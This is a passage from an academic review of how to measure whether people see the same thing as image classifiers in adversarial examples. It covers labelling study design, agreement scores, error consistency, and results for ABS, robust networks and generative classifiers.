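The share of people who give the new label rises steeply around the classifier's switching point only for the classifier that agrees with people. The third classifier would return 3 for many images that nearly everyone called a 5, but it would look best in a study that showed people only its minimal attack images and counted how many received the new label.

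The prediction does not apply to fixed-budget attacks, as one of the CIFAR-10 photographs illustrates. Bartoldson and colleagues altered a picture of a horse with the weaker attack they used in training, and the result could pass for either a horse or a dog. Within the same budget, the stronger AutoAttack produced an image that people no longer called a horse. If people had labelled only the second image, nobody could have told whether the network changed its label at the right point or too early.

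An average relabelling rate of 50% doesn't show that the classifier switches digits where people do, either. Suppose a classifier switches from 3 to 5 much too early on half of the images and much too late on the other half. Everyone would call the first group 3s and the second group 5s, so the average would still be 50%, although people weren't divided about any single image. The two cases differ in how much the rate varies between images. If 20 people label an image that is evenly balanced between two digits, the chance that 16 or more of them agree is only about 1%. If nearly all of the images produce that much agreement, the classifier's errors have cancelled out in the average.

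Even a very good classifier will probably fall short of 50%, because an attacker tries all the wrong digits and keeps the one that needs the smallest change. Suppose that people switch at a distance of 2, whichever digit the image is moving towards. Suppose the classifier also switches at 2 on average, but its switching distance for each of the nine wrong digits is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The smallest of the nine distances will then average about 1.55, and at that distance only about 14% of the invented people say 5.

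A low relabelling rate is therefore weak evidence that a classifier labels digits quite differently from people, unless the study also measures how much further the change must grow before people switch labels too. A study could measure this by showing people the same change at several sizes. In the example, most people would label the attack image at a distance of 1.55 as a 3, but their answers would split evenly if the change grew by less than a third. For an ordinary network, the change might have to grow many times over to produce an even split.

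An even split can also mean either that all 20 people are unsure or that ten are certain of a 3 and ten of a 5. A classifier that reports equal probabilities would match the group in both cases, but it would match each person only in the first. Researchers can distinguish the two cases with separate ratings for each digit, like those Golan and colleagues collected.

### A study that would settle the question for ABS

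A labelling study of ABS would need at least two other classifiers for comparison, such as the plain network and the network of Madry and colleagues. It could start with 100 random MNIST digits and, for each digit and classifier, take the smallest successful change found by any of several attacks. Using several attacks is important because Latent Descent blends digits by design.

The researchers would then show each change at 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times its size, giving 15 altered versions of each digit. The controls would be the unaltered digit and three copies with random noise, each matched in L2 size to one classifier's minimal attack. The unaltered versions would measure how hard some digits are to read before any attack. The noisy copies would show whether people change their answers just because the image is messy.

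Elsayed and colleagues' other method, turning the change upside down, would work badly for digits because the flipped change could also turn the image into a different digit. On a calculator display, moving the upper right stroke of a 3 to the upper left makes a 5. The same change upside down moves the lower right stroke to the lower left, which makes a 2.

The labellers should be people outside the research team who do not know that the images were attacked or which classifier each image came from. Each person would see only one version of each starting digit, because a labeller who had already seen the clean 3 would be more likely to call the attacked version a 3. Redgrave and Czajka showed people all five versions of a photograph, which suits a question about detecting changes.

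The answer options should include the ten digits, "none", and "either", with a space to name the two digits. Without "none", people who saw only a smudge would have to pick a digit, and their guesses would look like disagreement. The "either" option is needed to tell whether each person is unsure or the group is divided. Letting people choose freely would also avoid the problem in Zhou and Firestone's experiments, where participants had to guess a machine's answer.

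With 19 versions of each digit and 20 labels for each version, the study would need 38,000 labels, or 100 from each of 380 people. The number of people is close to the 330 Redgrave and Czajka recruited and well below the 1,800 in Zhou and Firestone's experiments. None of these studies of attacked images combines blinded labellers, extra answer options, matched noise and several sizes of change for a generative classifier.

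If Schott and colleagues are right, people should be divided over the full-size attacks on ABS, or answer "either", and the share who choose the new digit should rise quickly as the change grows. People should give the original label to the noisy copies, and to the attacks on the plain network at every size shown. If most people give the original label to the full-size attacks on ABS, and still do at one and a half times that size, then ABS has the same fault as the plain network, but it takes a larger change to reveal it. If nearly everyone already chooses the new digit at three quarters of full size, ABS is switching too late.

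The same design should also cover L∞ attacks. ABS is much weaker against these, so they would be the hardest test of the claim that its changes of answer are reasonable. For Binary ABS, the study should include grey strokes just below and just above 50% brightness, where the model starts rounding pixels to white. The classifier's answer could change completely between the two, although people would probably label them much the same because the brightness barely differs.

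## How to score agreement between a classifier and people

Researchers have to turn human labels into a score, and the choice of score can decide the result. In an invented example, an attack changes a digit classifier's answer on 100 images, and a panel labels each altered image. The panel agrees with the classifier's new label on 40 images, keeps the original label on 35, and reaches no consensus on 25. The table applies three scoring rules to these figures.

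| Rule for counting failures | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every changed answer is a failure | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| A changed answer is a failure only if the panel kept the original label | 35 of 100 | 35% |
| The same, but leaving out images without a consensus | 35 of 75 | 47% |

The relabelling rate depends just as much on how researchers count. It is 40% if they count only the images with an agreed new label, 53% (40 of 75) if they also exclude images without a consensus from the total, and 65% if they count every image that lost its original label.

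If Schott and colleagues are right, the 25 disputed images may be the ones on which the classifier did best, because people could read them as either digit. But a panel can also fail to agree because an image shows only a smudge, and then the classifier is wrong to label it a 5 with high confidence. Counting all 25 as successes therefore overstates its performance, but dropping them discards the best potential evidence that it has not failed.

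All three rules also ignore images on which the classifier should have changed its answer but didn't. Suppose researchers add 50 altered digits that the panel relabels, and the classifier matches the panel's new label on only 10. That is 40 invariance failures, a rate of 80%, but the figures in the table stay the same, as they would if the classifier had matched the panel on all 50.

Accuracy against human labels covers both kinds of image. The invented classifier gets 50 of the 125 images with a consensus right, or 40%, but this figure depends on the mix of images. If there were 500 added digits instead of 50, and the classifier still followed a fifth of them, accuracy would fall to 24%. If the set kept the original 50 and also included 1,000 unaltered digits, 990 of which the classifier got right, accuracy would rise to 92%. Reporting the 47% and the 80% separately avoids this problem,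 because neither figure changes when researchers collect more images of the other kind.

Accuracy is also unfair to the classifier that was attacked. Every image in the attack set is there because that classifier changed its answer, while a rival that was never attacked may have kept the original label, which is right on 35 of them. Golan and colleagues avoided this problem when comparing digit models by choosing 20 synthesised images for every pair of models, balanced so that each model had each digit as its target twice.

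### Why attacks must be the same size

A classifier that is harder to fool will usually have a higher relabelling rate, even if its attack images are no more meaningful, because fooling it takes larger changes. Suppose that attacks on two classifiers alter digits in equally meaningful ways, and that for both, people relabel 2% of the images when the change has an L2 size of 1, 20% at a size of 2, and 60% at a size of 3. If attacks fool one classifier at a size of 1 and the other at a size of 3, the relabelling rates are 2% and 60%, and the difference is due entirely to size.

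The median attack on ABS had a size of 2.3, compared with 1.1 for the plain network, so the attack images for ABS might look more meaningful partly because they contain more change. To test this, researchers could enlarge the changes that fooled the plain network to 2.3 and have people label the resulting images and the attacks on ABS. If people still saw the original digit in the enlarged attacks but were divided over the attacks on ABS, size could not explain the difference.

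Pixels cannot go below black or above white, so enlarging a change may cut some of it off, and the researchers should measure its size again afterwards. Running a new attack on the plain network with a budget of 2.3 would test something slightly different, since the attack could choose a new direction. Using only digits for which both classifiers need the same size of change would be worse, because those are the digits on which the plain network is unusually robust and ABS is unusually weak.

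Binary ABS and the network of Madry and colleagues have nearly the same median L2 distance, the closest match among published comparisons. L2 size therefore cannot explain why Schott and colleagues found the Binary ABS images more meaningful. Visibility might explain it, since a change of the same L2 size could be a few grey strokes or a faint speckle over the whole image.

### Graded ratings

Golan and colleagues collected their separate ratings for the ten digits from 30 people, each of whom saw 820 images and so gave 8,200 ratings. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between each person's ratings and each model's probabilities:

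r = Σ (h − h̄)(m − m̄) / √[ Σ (h − h̄)² · Σ (m − m̄)² ]

Here h is a person's rating for one digit in one image, m is the model's probability for the same digit and image, and h̄ and m̄ are their averages. The sums run over all images and digits. A model's score is the average of its correlations with each person.

This score rises when a model gives high probabilities to the digits that people rate highly, including when both split their answers between 3 and 5. It doesn't depend on overall scale, so a model whose probabilities were exactly half of people's ratings would score a perfect 1. Easy cases also raise the score a lot, because most of the ten digits are clearly absent from most images.

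A classifier's ratings can correlate strongly with people's even when it misses ambiguity that people see. Suppose everyone sees a 3 in one image and rates 3 and 5 at 50% each for another. A model that returns 3 with certainty for both images misses the ambiguity in the second, yet its correlation with people over the 20 ratings, one per digit for each image, is 0.85.

The researchers' choices before the comparison also affect the agreement score. Golan and colleagues rescaled each model's outputs to correct overconfidence. They also replaced the usual final step, which forces the probabilities to add up to 1, so that a model could detect several digits or none. In pilot runs of a second experiment, which used small photographs, some people rated every category at zero unless the picture looked natural. The final instructions asked people to rate a category at 25% or more if the image reminded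 them of it.

Cross-entropy is another score for graded answers:

H = −Σ h(y) log p(y|x)

where h(y) is now the share of people who choose label y. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, applied it to CIFAR-10H, a set of CIFAR-10 photographs that many people have labelled. Lower values are better, but even a perfect model cannot reach zero on an image that divides people. One group of people predicts another with a cross-entropy of 0.55, which Chang Ortega and colleagues treat as the practical limit.

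Cross-entropy fails to measure agreement on minimal attack images because the classifier's two leading classes are tied. If those classes are 3 and 5 and they take up all the probability, each gets one half. The score is then −log ½, or 0.69, whether everybody sees a 3, everybody sees a 5, or half see each. Subtracting the entropy of people's answers fixes this. The result is 0 if people are evenly divided and 0.69 if they are unanimous.

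### The noise ceiling

People disagree with each other, so no model can agree with all of them. Researchers call the best agreement any model could reach the noise ceiling. Suppose three people label ten images, agreeing on six and splitting two against one on the other four. A classifier does best by returning the majority label every time, which matches the average person on 87% of the images. A classifier that matches the average person on 80% is therefore 7 points below the noise ceiling, although it is 20 points below perfect agreement.

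The 87% is an upper bound, because it uses these three people's own answers to choose the labels. A lower bound comes from predicting each person's answer from the other two, with a coin toss when they differ. The prediction is right on the six easy images. On a split image, it is wrong for the odd one out and right half the time for the other two. That gives 73% overall. A model that had learned everything people have in common should do at least this well.

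Golan and colleagues calculated both bounds for their ratings. For the lower bound, they correlated each person's ratings with the average of everyone else's. For the upper bound, they searched for the single set of ratings that correlated best with everyone's. None of their models reached even the lower bound, so disagreement among people could not fully explain the models' errors.

The highest agreement a classifier can reach with people depends heavily on the images. If people split evenly between 3 and 5 on every image, no classifier that gives one label can match more than half of them, and one that picks randomly between the two digits does just as well. Accuracy is then useless for ranking classifiers, even though these are the kind of images Schott and colleagues hoped for.

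### Error consistency

Two classifiers can both be 90% accurate and make entirely different mistakes. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to measure whether two decision makers, human or machine, go wrong on the same images. The formula is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement corrected for chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

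The observed overlap is the share of images on which the classifier and people are both right or both wrong. The expected overlap is what that share would be if their errors were independent, p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are their accuracies.

Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of images and a person on 90%. The overlap expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the observed overlap is 0.80, then κ = 0.06/0.26, or about 0.23. A κ of 0 means chance agreement, and 1 means both are right and wrong on the same images. This pair can't reach 1 because their accuracies differ. Even if the person made errors only where the classifier did, the overlap would be 0.90 and κ would be about 0.62.

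*Beyond accuracy* compared people with networks on 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network. Between ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the primate brain, κ was 0.71, so the two networks' mistakes were much more like each other's than like people's.

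Error consistency suits images whose correct label nobody disputes, but not attack images. If the original label counts as correct, the classifier is wrong on every successful attack, so p₁ is 0. In the invented example, the panel kept the original label on 35 of the 100 images, so the observed overlap is 0.65. The expected overlap is 0 × 0.35 + 1 × 0.65, which is also 0.65, so κ is zero. It would be zero for any other number of relabelled images too, however often people chose the classifier's new label.

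Taking the panel's label as correct also makes κ zero, because the panel is then right every time and both the observed and the expected overlap equal the classifier's accuracy.

Error consistency also depends only on whether each answer is right. If an altered 3 looks like an 8 to people and the classifier returns 5, both are wrong, which counts as agreement. Kappa can instead be computed on the labels themselves. The observed agreement is then the share of images that people and the classifier label the same way. The expected agreement is the sum, over all labels, of the rate at which people use the label times the rate at which the classifier uses it.

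Suppose a person and a classifier each label 50 of 100 altered digits correctly. Both are right on 40 images and both are wrong on another 40, so error consistency is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. If they use all ten digits equally often, the agreement on labels expected by chance is 0.1. Kappa on the labels is then 0.78 if they always make the same mistake on the 40 images they both get wrong, and 0.33 if they never do. Error consistency is 0.6 in either case.

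Kappa on labels needs no correct answer, so it fits this dispute better, but it does need a varied set of images. If every image is a 3 pushed towards 5, the classifier returns 5 every time and kappa is zero however people label the images. The answers "none" and "either" need special treatment because most classifiers cannot give them.

Error consistency has two further problems even on suitable images. It corrects for chance but still depends partly on accuracy. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) attributes at least part of the low agreement between people and networks in the original study to the large gap in their accuracies. Error consistency is also noisy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recalculated published values with 95% confidence intervals and found that the intervals for different models overlap,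 so the data do not settle which model agrees best with people. The data still clearly show that people agree more with each other than with models.

### Perceptual distances and gradients

Researchers sometimes avoid collecting new labels by using a distance meant to reflect how similar two images look to people. The best known is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It runs both images through an image-recognition network and adds up the weighted squared differences between the network's internal responses at several layers. Its designers fitted the weights to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked more like a reference patch. People reach only about 83% on that task, according to Chang Ortega and colleagues.

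A low LPIPS distance between an attack image and its original suggests that the two look similar, but not that they show the same digit. Closing the gaps on the left of a 3 turns it into an 8, yet this may change LPIPS less than redrawing the 3 with a much thicker pen. A high distance doesn't show that an attack image is meaningful either, because heavy random noise also produces one. Attackers may also be able to fool LPIPS directly, since it relies on the kind of network that attacks already fool. LPIPS is probably most useful here as a second measure of perturbation size, alongside L2, when researchers compare relabelling rates at equal size.

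Another shortcut uses the gradient of a classifier's score with respect to the image, which shows how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the score. Researchers can display the gradient as a picture, and if it resembles the object, they may conclude that the classifier responds to the features people use.

For the simplified version of ABS with one fixed drawing per digit, the gradient of the lead of 5 over 3 is exactly

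(m₅ − m₃) / σ²

which is the pattern of ink that the cheapest attack adds and removes, so it looks meaningful by construction. When the widths differ between pixels, each difference is divided by that pixel's own σ². In the earlier four-pixel example, where one classifier assumed a width of 0.01 for the last pixel, the gradient from A towards B is (−1, 0, 1, 100). The picture would show a single bright pixel that people would never use, so a gradient can expose a classifier of that kind.

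But you can't tell from a gradient where the label changes. Adding a constant to the score for 3 leaves the gradient unchanged, but the classifier then keeps the label 3 for longer as the image changes, perhaps long after people see a 5. A classifier could therefore have perfectly digit-like gradients and many invariance failures. For Binary ABS, the rounding leaves no useful gradient to inspect.

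A more careful version compares the regions a model relies on with the regions people rely on. Chang Ortega and colleagues used ClickMe, a dataset in which people clicked on the parts of a photograph that helped them recognise the object. They correlated these maps with maps of each model's reliance, then divided the correlation by the agreement between people to correct for disagreement among them. This score measures which regions a model uses, but not what it infers from them. Two classifiers could both rely on the left side of a digit and still differ on whether the loop there is closed.

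### Text-to-image models used as classifiers

Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023) report the best-known scores for generative classifiers on photographs in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*. They turned three text-to-image models into classifiers: the diffusion models Imagen and Stable Diffusion, and Parti, which generates an image piece by piece.

For the diffusion models, they added noise to a test image and had the model remove it with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". They repeated this for every class and chose the class whose reconstruction was closest to the original in squared distance. This approximates the Bayesian rule that ABS uses, with all classes treated as equally likely. Parti gives the likelihood directly.

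The models were tested on 17 sets of images from a benchmark that also includes 85,120 answers from 90 people. Twelve of the sets apply distortions such as noise or blur at several strengths. The other five include sketches, silhouettes and pictures with conflicting cues, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. None of the sets contains attacks, so the results do not show how people would label images made to fool these classifiers.

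Of the scores, shape bias drew the most attention. Researchers take pictures whose shape and texture suggest different classes, keep those on which the classifier chose either the shape or the texture, and report the share on which it chose the shape. Imagen scored 99%, Stable Diffusion 93% and Parti 92%. People averaged 96%, with individuals ranging from 92% to 99%.

Shape bias ignores every picture on which the classifier chose neither cue. On the 1,200 pictures in the test, a classifier could give the shape 99 times, the texture once and a wrong answer 1,100 times, and still score 99%. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) therefore report accuracy next to shape bias. They also moved the shape bias of a model that answers questions about images from 49% to 72% by changing only the wording of the prompt, with little effect on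 its accuracy.

Imagen scored 0.31 on error consistency with people, the highest value at the time, while Stable Diffusion scored 0.26 and Parti 0.23. CLIP, a discriminative model trained to match images with captions, scored 0.28, higher than two of the three generative classifiers. Jaini and colleagues also trained and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on images with the kind of noise that diffusion models learn to remove. Its shape bias, another measure of human-likeness, rose from 21% to 78%, but its error consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.18 and its accuracy from 56% to 43%.

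Jaini and colleagues' evidence on ambiguous images bears more directly on the dispute, though they judged the results by eye and did not score them. They used four such images, including the famous drawing that can be seen as a rabbit or a duck. When they prompted the models for each animal in turn, the reconstructions showed a rabbit facing right or a duck facing left, as people see them.

Later work casts doubt on the explanation for Imagen's scores. Jaini and colleagues had shrunk the images to 64 by 64 pixels for Imagen, which removes fine detail. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, removed the same detail for an open version of CLIP without retraining it. They either blurred the test images or shrank and re-enlarged them. The table shows their results on the same benchmark.

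| Classifier | Shape bias | Accuracy on the 17 sets | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Open CLIP, original images | 60% | 78% | 0.28 |
| Open CLIP, images shrunk to 64 by 64 | 91% | 75% | 0.35 |
| Open CLIP, blurred images | 96% | 72% | 0.37 |
| People, on average | 96% | 72% | 0.43 |

Wolff and colleagues conclude that the shrinking largely explains Imagen's agreement with people. They chose the amount of blur that scored best on the benchmark itself, which probably raised the score. But a filter based on 1979 measurements of human vision did almost as well, with an error consistency of 0.365.

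Shrinking cannot explain the shape bias of Stable Diffusion (93%) or Parti (92%), because Jaini and colleagues enlarged the 224 by 224 pixel originals to 512 by 512 for Stable Diffusion and 256 by 256 for Parti. However, neither model's error consistency with people was ever higher than CLIP's, so there is less agreement to explain for these two models.

The people in this benchmark saw each image for only 200 milliseconds. Wolff and colleagues argue that blur helps because it imitates what the eye passes on in that time. The match might therefore be weaker for people who can study an altered digit without a time limit, as they could in most of the labelling studies.

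They also calculated that the best error consistency any model could reach on the benchmark is 0.674, well above the 0.43 that people reach with each other. This is possible because the majority label can match people more often than they match each other. For the three people with ten images, the majority label matched each person on 87% of the images on average, while two people matched each other on only 73%. A model can therefore agree with people more than they agree with each other, although Chang Ortega and colleagues treat agreement between people as a ceiling, with a slightly different value of 0.39. Reaching 0.674 would require an accuracy of 67%. As accuracy approaches 100%, the best possible κ falls to zero, because a model that never errs cannot share people's errors.

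The gap remains on newer and harder images. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark built to be difficult for models trained on very large web image collections, reports error consistencies between 0.15 and 0.45.

Chang Ortega and colleagues trained one network design eleven times, changing only a weight that shifts the training objective from purely discriminative (0) to purely generative (1). The weight that gave the best agreement with people depended on the score. It was about 0.3 for the ClickMe maps, 0.5 for judgements of how glossy a surface looks, 0.6 for the similarity of image patches, and 0.8 for the spread of human labels on CIFAR-10H. Reporting only one of these scores could therefore favour a mostly discriminative model or a mostly generative one. The mixed models had higher error consistency than both extremes, but lower than Imagen and Stable Diffusion.

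*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) compared diffusion classifiers with an open version of CLIP that uses the same text encoder. The diffusion classifiers were better at matching properties to the right objects, but they relied considerably more on the background. An attacker might therefore be able to change the label by altering the background while people still see the same object. A test made of distortions and conflicting cues would not reveal this.

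## Whether generative modelling or robustness in general produces the effect

Unlike an ordinary network, ABS models what the images of each digit look like, and small changes seldom fool it. Either difference could explain why its attack images look meaningful. A classifier that ignores small distracting changes, whether generative or not, may have little left to respond to except the features people use.

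Adversarially trained networks help to show whether generative modelling or robustness in general produces the effect, because they are trained to be robust but not to model the images. If only generative modelling produces meaningful attack images, attacks on these networks should look meaningless to people.

### Images that make two models disagree

The main evidence in favour of generative modelling comes from Golan and colleagues. Ordinary test images rarely distinguish good models, because good models label nearly all of them the same way. The researchers therefore synthesised controversial stimuli, which are images that two models confidently label differently. To make model A return 7 and model B return 3, they searched for an image x with a high value of

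c(x) = min{ p_A(7|x), 1 − p_A(3|x), p_B(3|x), 1 − p_B(7|x) }

where p_A(7|x) is the probability that model A gives to the image containing a 7. The score equals the smallest of the four terms. Suppose A gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.02 to 3, while B gives 0.90 to 3 and 0.05 to 7. The score is then 0.90. If A gave 0.95 to both digits, the score would fall to 0.05, because A would agree with B that the image contains a 3.

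The formula does not contain the true label, so the search needs no assumption about what people would see. People only have to judge the finished image. Because the two models give incompatible answers, that judgement counts against at least one of them, and against both if people see neither predicted digit. The method cannot find mistakes that the models share, because an image that both models misclassify in the same way gets a low score.

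Each search started from random noise, so any recognizable digit in the result came from one of the models rather than a starting picture. The researchers allowed up to five attempts and required a score of at least 0.75 for an image to count as controversial. In the digit experiment, they compared nine models in 36 pairs and used 20 images per pair, for a total of 720 controversial images. They added 100 ordinary MNIST test digits.

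### Digits

Two of the nine models, ABS and a Gaussian kernel density estimator, are generative. The estimator places a bell-shaped bump of fixed width around every training image of a digit and adds up the bumps to get the class-conditional likelihood. The other seven models include two adversarially trained networks and a capsule network, which represents each digit with a small group of numbers. The table gives the average correlation between each model's probabilities and the ratings of the 30 people.

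| Model | All 820 images | 720 controversial images | 100 ordinary digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Capsule network, classifying by reconstruction | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.91 |
| Gaussian kernel density estimator | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Network adversarially trained under L2 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Convolutional network also trained on non-digits | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
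| Capsule network, ordinary output | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Network adversarially trained under L∞ | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Convolutional network | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

ABS predicted people's ratings significantly better than every other model on the full set, but it did not reach the noise ceiling. The order of the models stayed similar when Golan and colleagues recalibrated each model to fit people's ratings, or when they scored the models by squared error instead of correlation.

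The two capsule network rows come from the same trained network. One takes the label directly from the numbers the network computes for each digit. The other uses a decoder to reconstruct the image once for each digit and picks the digit whose reconstruction is closest to the image, which is nearly the rule ABS uses. Switching from the first method to the second raised the correlation on controversial images from 0.44 to 0.57 and barely changed it on ordinary digits. This is the study's best evidence that comparing an image with a reconstruction for each class matters in itself. But the network adversarially trained under L2, which does not reconstruct images, also reached 0.57.

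On the ordinary digits, ABS did worse than all the discriminative models. It mislabels only about 1% of such digits, so wrong labels cannot account for much of the gap. ABS probably gives too little probability to unusual handwriting that people read without hesitation. The overall ranking therefore depends on the mix of images, 88% of which were controversial. A simple average of the scores on the two kinds of image would put the capsule network's reconstruction rule slightly ahead of ABS, at 0.74 against 0.73.

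Golan and colleagues also checked three other explanations for the advantage of ABS:

- ABS has a separate network for each digit. They trained ten separate convolutional networks, one to detect each digit, and found no sign that these agreed better with people.
- Discriminative networks might do better if they first learned to see natural images, as people do. The researchers took a network trained on ImageNet photographs and trained simple digit classifiers on the responses of each of its 13 convolutional layers. ABS still agreed better with people.
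- The search might favour ABS because it starts from noise. Starting from real images of a 3, a 7 or an 8 did not change the result.

These controls were judged by looking at the images, without new ratings. None of them tests robustness, which would require a discriminative network as hard to fool as ABS. The network trained under L2 is the closest substitute in the study.

The controversial images also provide little evidence about where a model's boundary lies. Both models have to be confident, so the images fall well inside the regions where each gives its answer. ABS could agree with people on all of these images and still switch from 3 to 5 earlier or later than people do.

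### Small photographs

For the second experiment, Golan and colleagues used CIFAR-10. In place of ABS, which reportedly fails to scale to these photographs, they tested a joint energy model, which is part generative and part discriminative. An ordinary network calculates a score f_y(x) for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y|x) = e^(f_y(x)) / Σ e^(f_c(x))

where the sum runs over all classes c. Adding the same amount to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so an ordinary network makes no use of the overall size of its scores. The joint energy model uses it to say how likely the image itself is:

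p(x) ∝ Σ e^(f_c(x))

Training lowers the classification error, as usual, and also raises this likelihood for real photographs. The version in the experiment adjusted each input in 20 small steps to raise its likelihood before classifying it.

The researchers used 20 controversial images for each of the 21 pairs of the seven models, 420 in all, and added 60 ordinary photographs. They ran the experiment twice, each time with 30 new people and new images, and the results were almost identical. The table pools the two runs.

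| Model | All images | Controversial images | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint energy model | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| Network adversarially trained under L∞ | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Network adversarially trained under L2 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network first trained on ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| Predictive coding network | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Wide residual network | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
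| Gaussian kernel density estimator | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The joint energy model was significantly better than all the others on the full set, and again no model reached the noise ceiling. But on the controversial images alone, it did not differ significantly from the adversarially trained networks. Its lead came from the ordinary photographs, on which adversarial training is known to reduce accuracy. The two adversarially trained networks mislabelled 13% and 18% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 10% for the joint energy model.

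The wide residual network has the same architecture as the joint energy model and was trained with the same code, but without the generative part or the refinement steps. Its correlation on the controversial images was 0.16, less than half that of the joint energy model, so the generative part and the refinement together made a large difference. But the generative part also makes the network more robust to attacks, so the comparison changes generative modelling and robustness at the same time. The adversarially trained networks got nearly the same correlation as the joint energy model from robustness alone.

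The kernel density estimator shows that modelling the images is not enough to produce the effect. It used the same rule in both experiments and was second only to ABS on the controversial digits, but it mislabelled 61% of the photographs and agreed least with people on them. Two handwritten threes often share many pixels, but two photographs of horses may share almost none, so closeness to stored photographs is weak evidence of what an image shows.

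Golan and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that human recognition includes elements of generative inference. The results are consistent with this, but also with the explanation that robustness from any source brings a model closer to people.

### Robust networks that do not model images

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues showed early on that adversarial training can produce the same effect. They plotted how much each pixel influenced the loss for ordinary and adversarially trained networks on digits, CIFAR-10 and a reduced set of ImageNet classes. The plots for the ordinary networks looked like noise, while those for the adversarially trained networks followed the edges and other features of the object.

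Tsipras and colleagues also attacked the networks with budgets much larger than those used in training. The attacked images looked like noisy copies of the original for ordinary networks, but often looked like another class for robust networks. Gradually blending the original into the attacked image gave a smooth transition between the two classes, an effect previously associated with generative models. They judged the images themselves, as Schott and colleagues did for ABS, so this evidence has the same weakness.

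Their theory explains why training on attacked inputs would change what a network relies on. Suppose the label is +1 or −1. One feature matches the label 95% of the time, and each of 10,000 others has a mean of 0.04 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, and its sign matches the label more than 99.99% of the time. A classifier trained in the ordinary way therefore relies on that average. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.08 moves the average from 0.04 to −0.04 times the label, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. Adversarial training makes the classifier rely instead on the strong feature, which is right 95% of the time and which changes smaller than 1 cannot reverse.

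The example is also evidence that good generative modelling does not guarantee robustness. A classifier that knew the exact distribution of both classes would use the weak features too, and the same attack would fool it. Tsipras and colleagues note that no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on this data. After the attack, the input is typical of the wrong class in 10,000 of its 10,001 features. Whether people would also assign it to that class depends on whether they notice shifts of 0.08.

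In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) later tested with human participants whether attacks on robust networks change what people see. They used four discriminative ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and three with adversarial training at L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. With each network, they altered photographs from nine broad categories, such as dog, bird and crab, so that the network would either stop choosing the right category or choose a specified wrong one.

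The researchers recruited 119 people online. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then picked one of the nine categories, with no time limit. Each session mixed 100 test images, most of them altered, with unaltered photographs and a few plain shapes. The researchers used the shapes to measure how often each person answered carelessly, and corrected the results for this.

Most of the results concern L2 changes of up to 30. This is well below the typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs, and random noise of this size does not stop people from recognising the object. It is still large compared with the changes usual in the attack literature. Spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values in an image, a change of 30 would shift each value by about 20 on the 0 to 255 scale.

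At this size, the changes designed with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the changes were designed with the network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. But people had to choose from nine options with no "none", so those who could make out nothing and guessed would miss the original category 89% of the time. The result doesn't show whether the attack made the photographs look like something else or just made them unrecognisable.

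In the experiment with chosen categories, people picked the category the researchers had aimed for about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 11%. The figure was 51% for photographs of the same categories from other sources, 55% for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media, and 70% for pure noise, although the noise images often looked unconvincing for some categories. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, which suggests that a brief first glance does not explain the result. The study did not test unlimited viewing.

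Gaziv and colleagues gave every network the same perturbation budget, so their comparison with the ordinary network is fair, unlike comparisons between ABS and other models. The difference in people's answers must therefore come from the direction of the change. The researchers also moved each photograph towards a real photograph of the chosen category. They moved it a distance of 30 out of about 130, less than a quarter of the way, and this did not affect people's answers. For photographs, mixing in some of another image changes what people see much less than following a robust network does.

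These attacks used fixed budgets up to ten times the training budget, so the images don't show the smallest change that fools the network. To measure whether the network and people change their answers at the same point, the researchers tested the altered images on a second network with the same design but a different random start. Disrupting people's answers as much as this network's took about twice as large a change. The robust network therefore usually changes its answer too early, when many people would still see the original object. This fits Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that people could still recognise most of the photographs that fooled their robust network.

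Generative modelling is thus not necessary for attacks to produce images that people relabel. It is not sufficient for robustness either, since Fetaya and colleagues fooled their generative flow models on every digit with small changes.

### A proposed common cause

A classifier has perceptually aligned gradients when the direction in which its score changes fastest looks meaningful to people. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, credit Simran Kaur and colleagues with the term and propose an explanation that covers both robust and generative classifiers.

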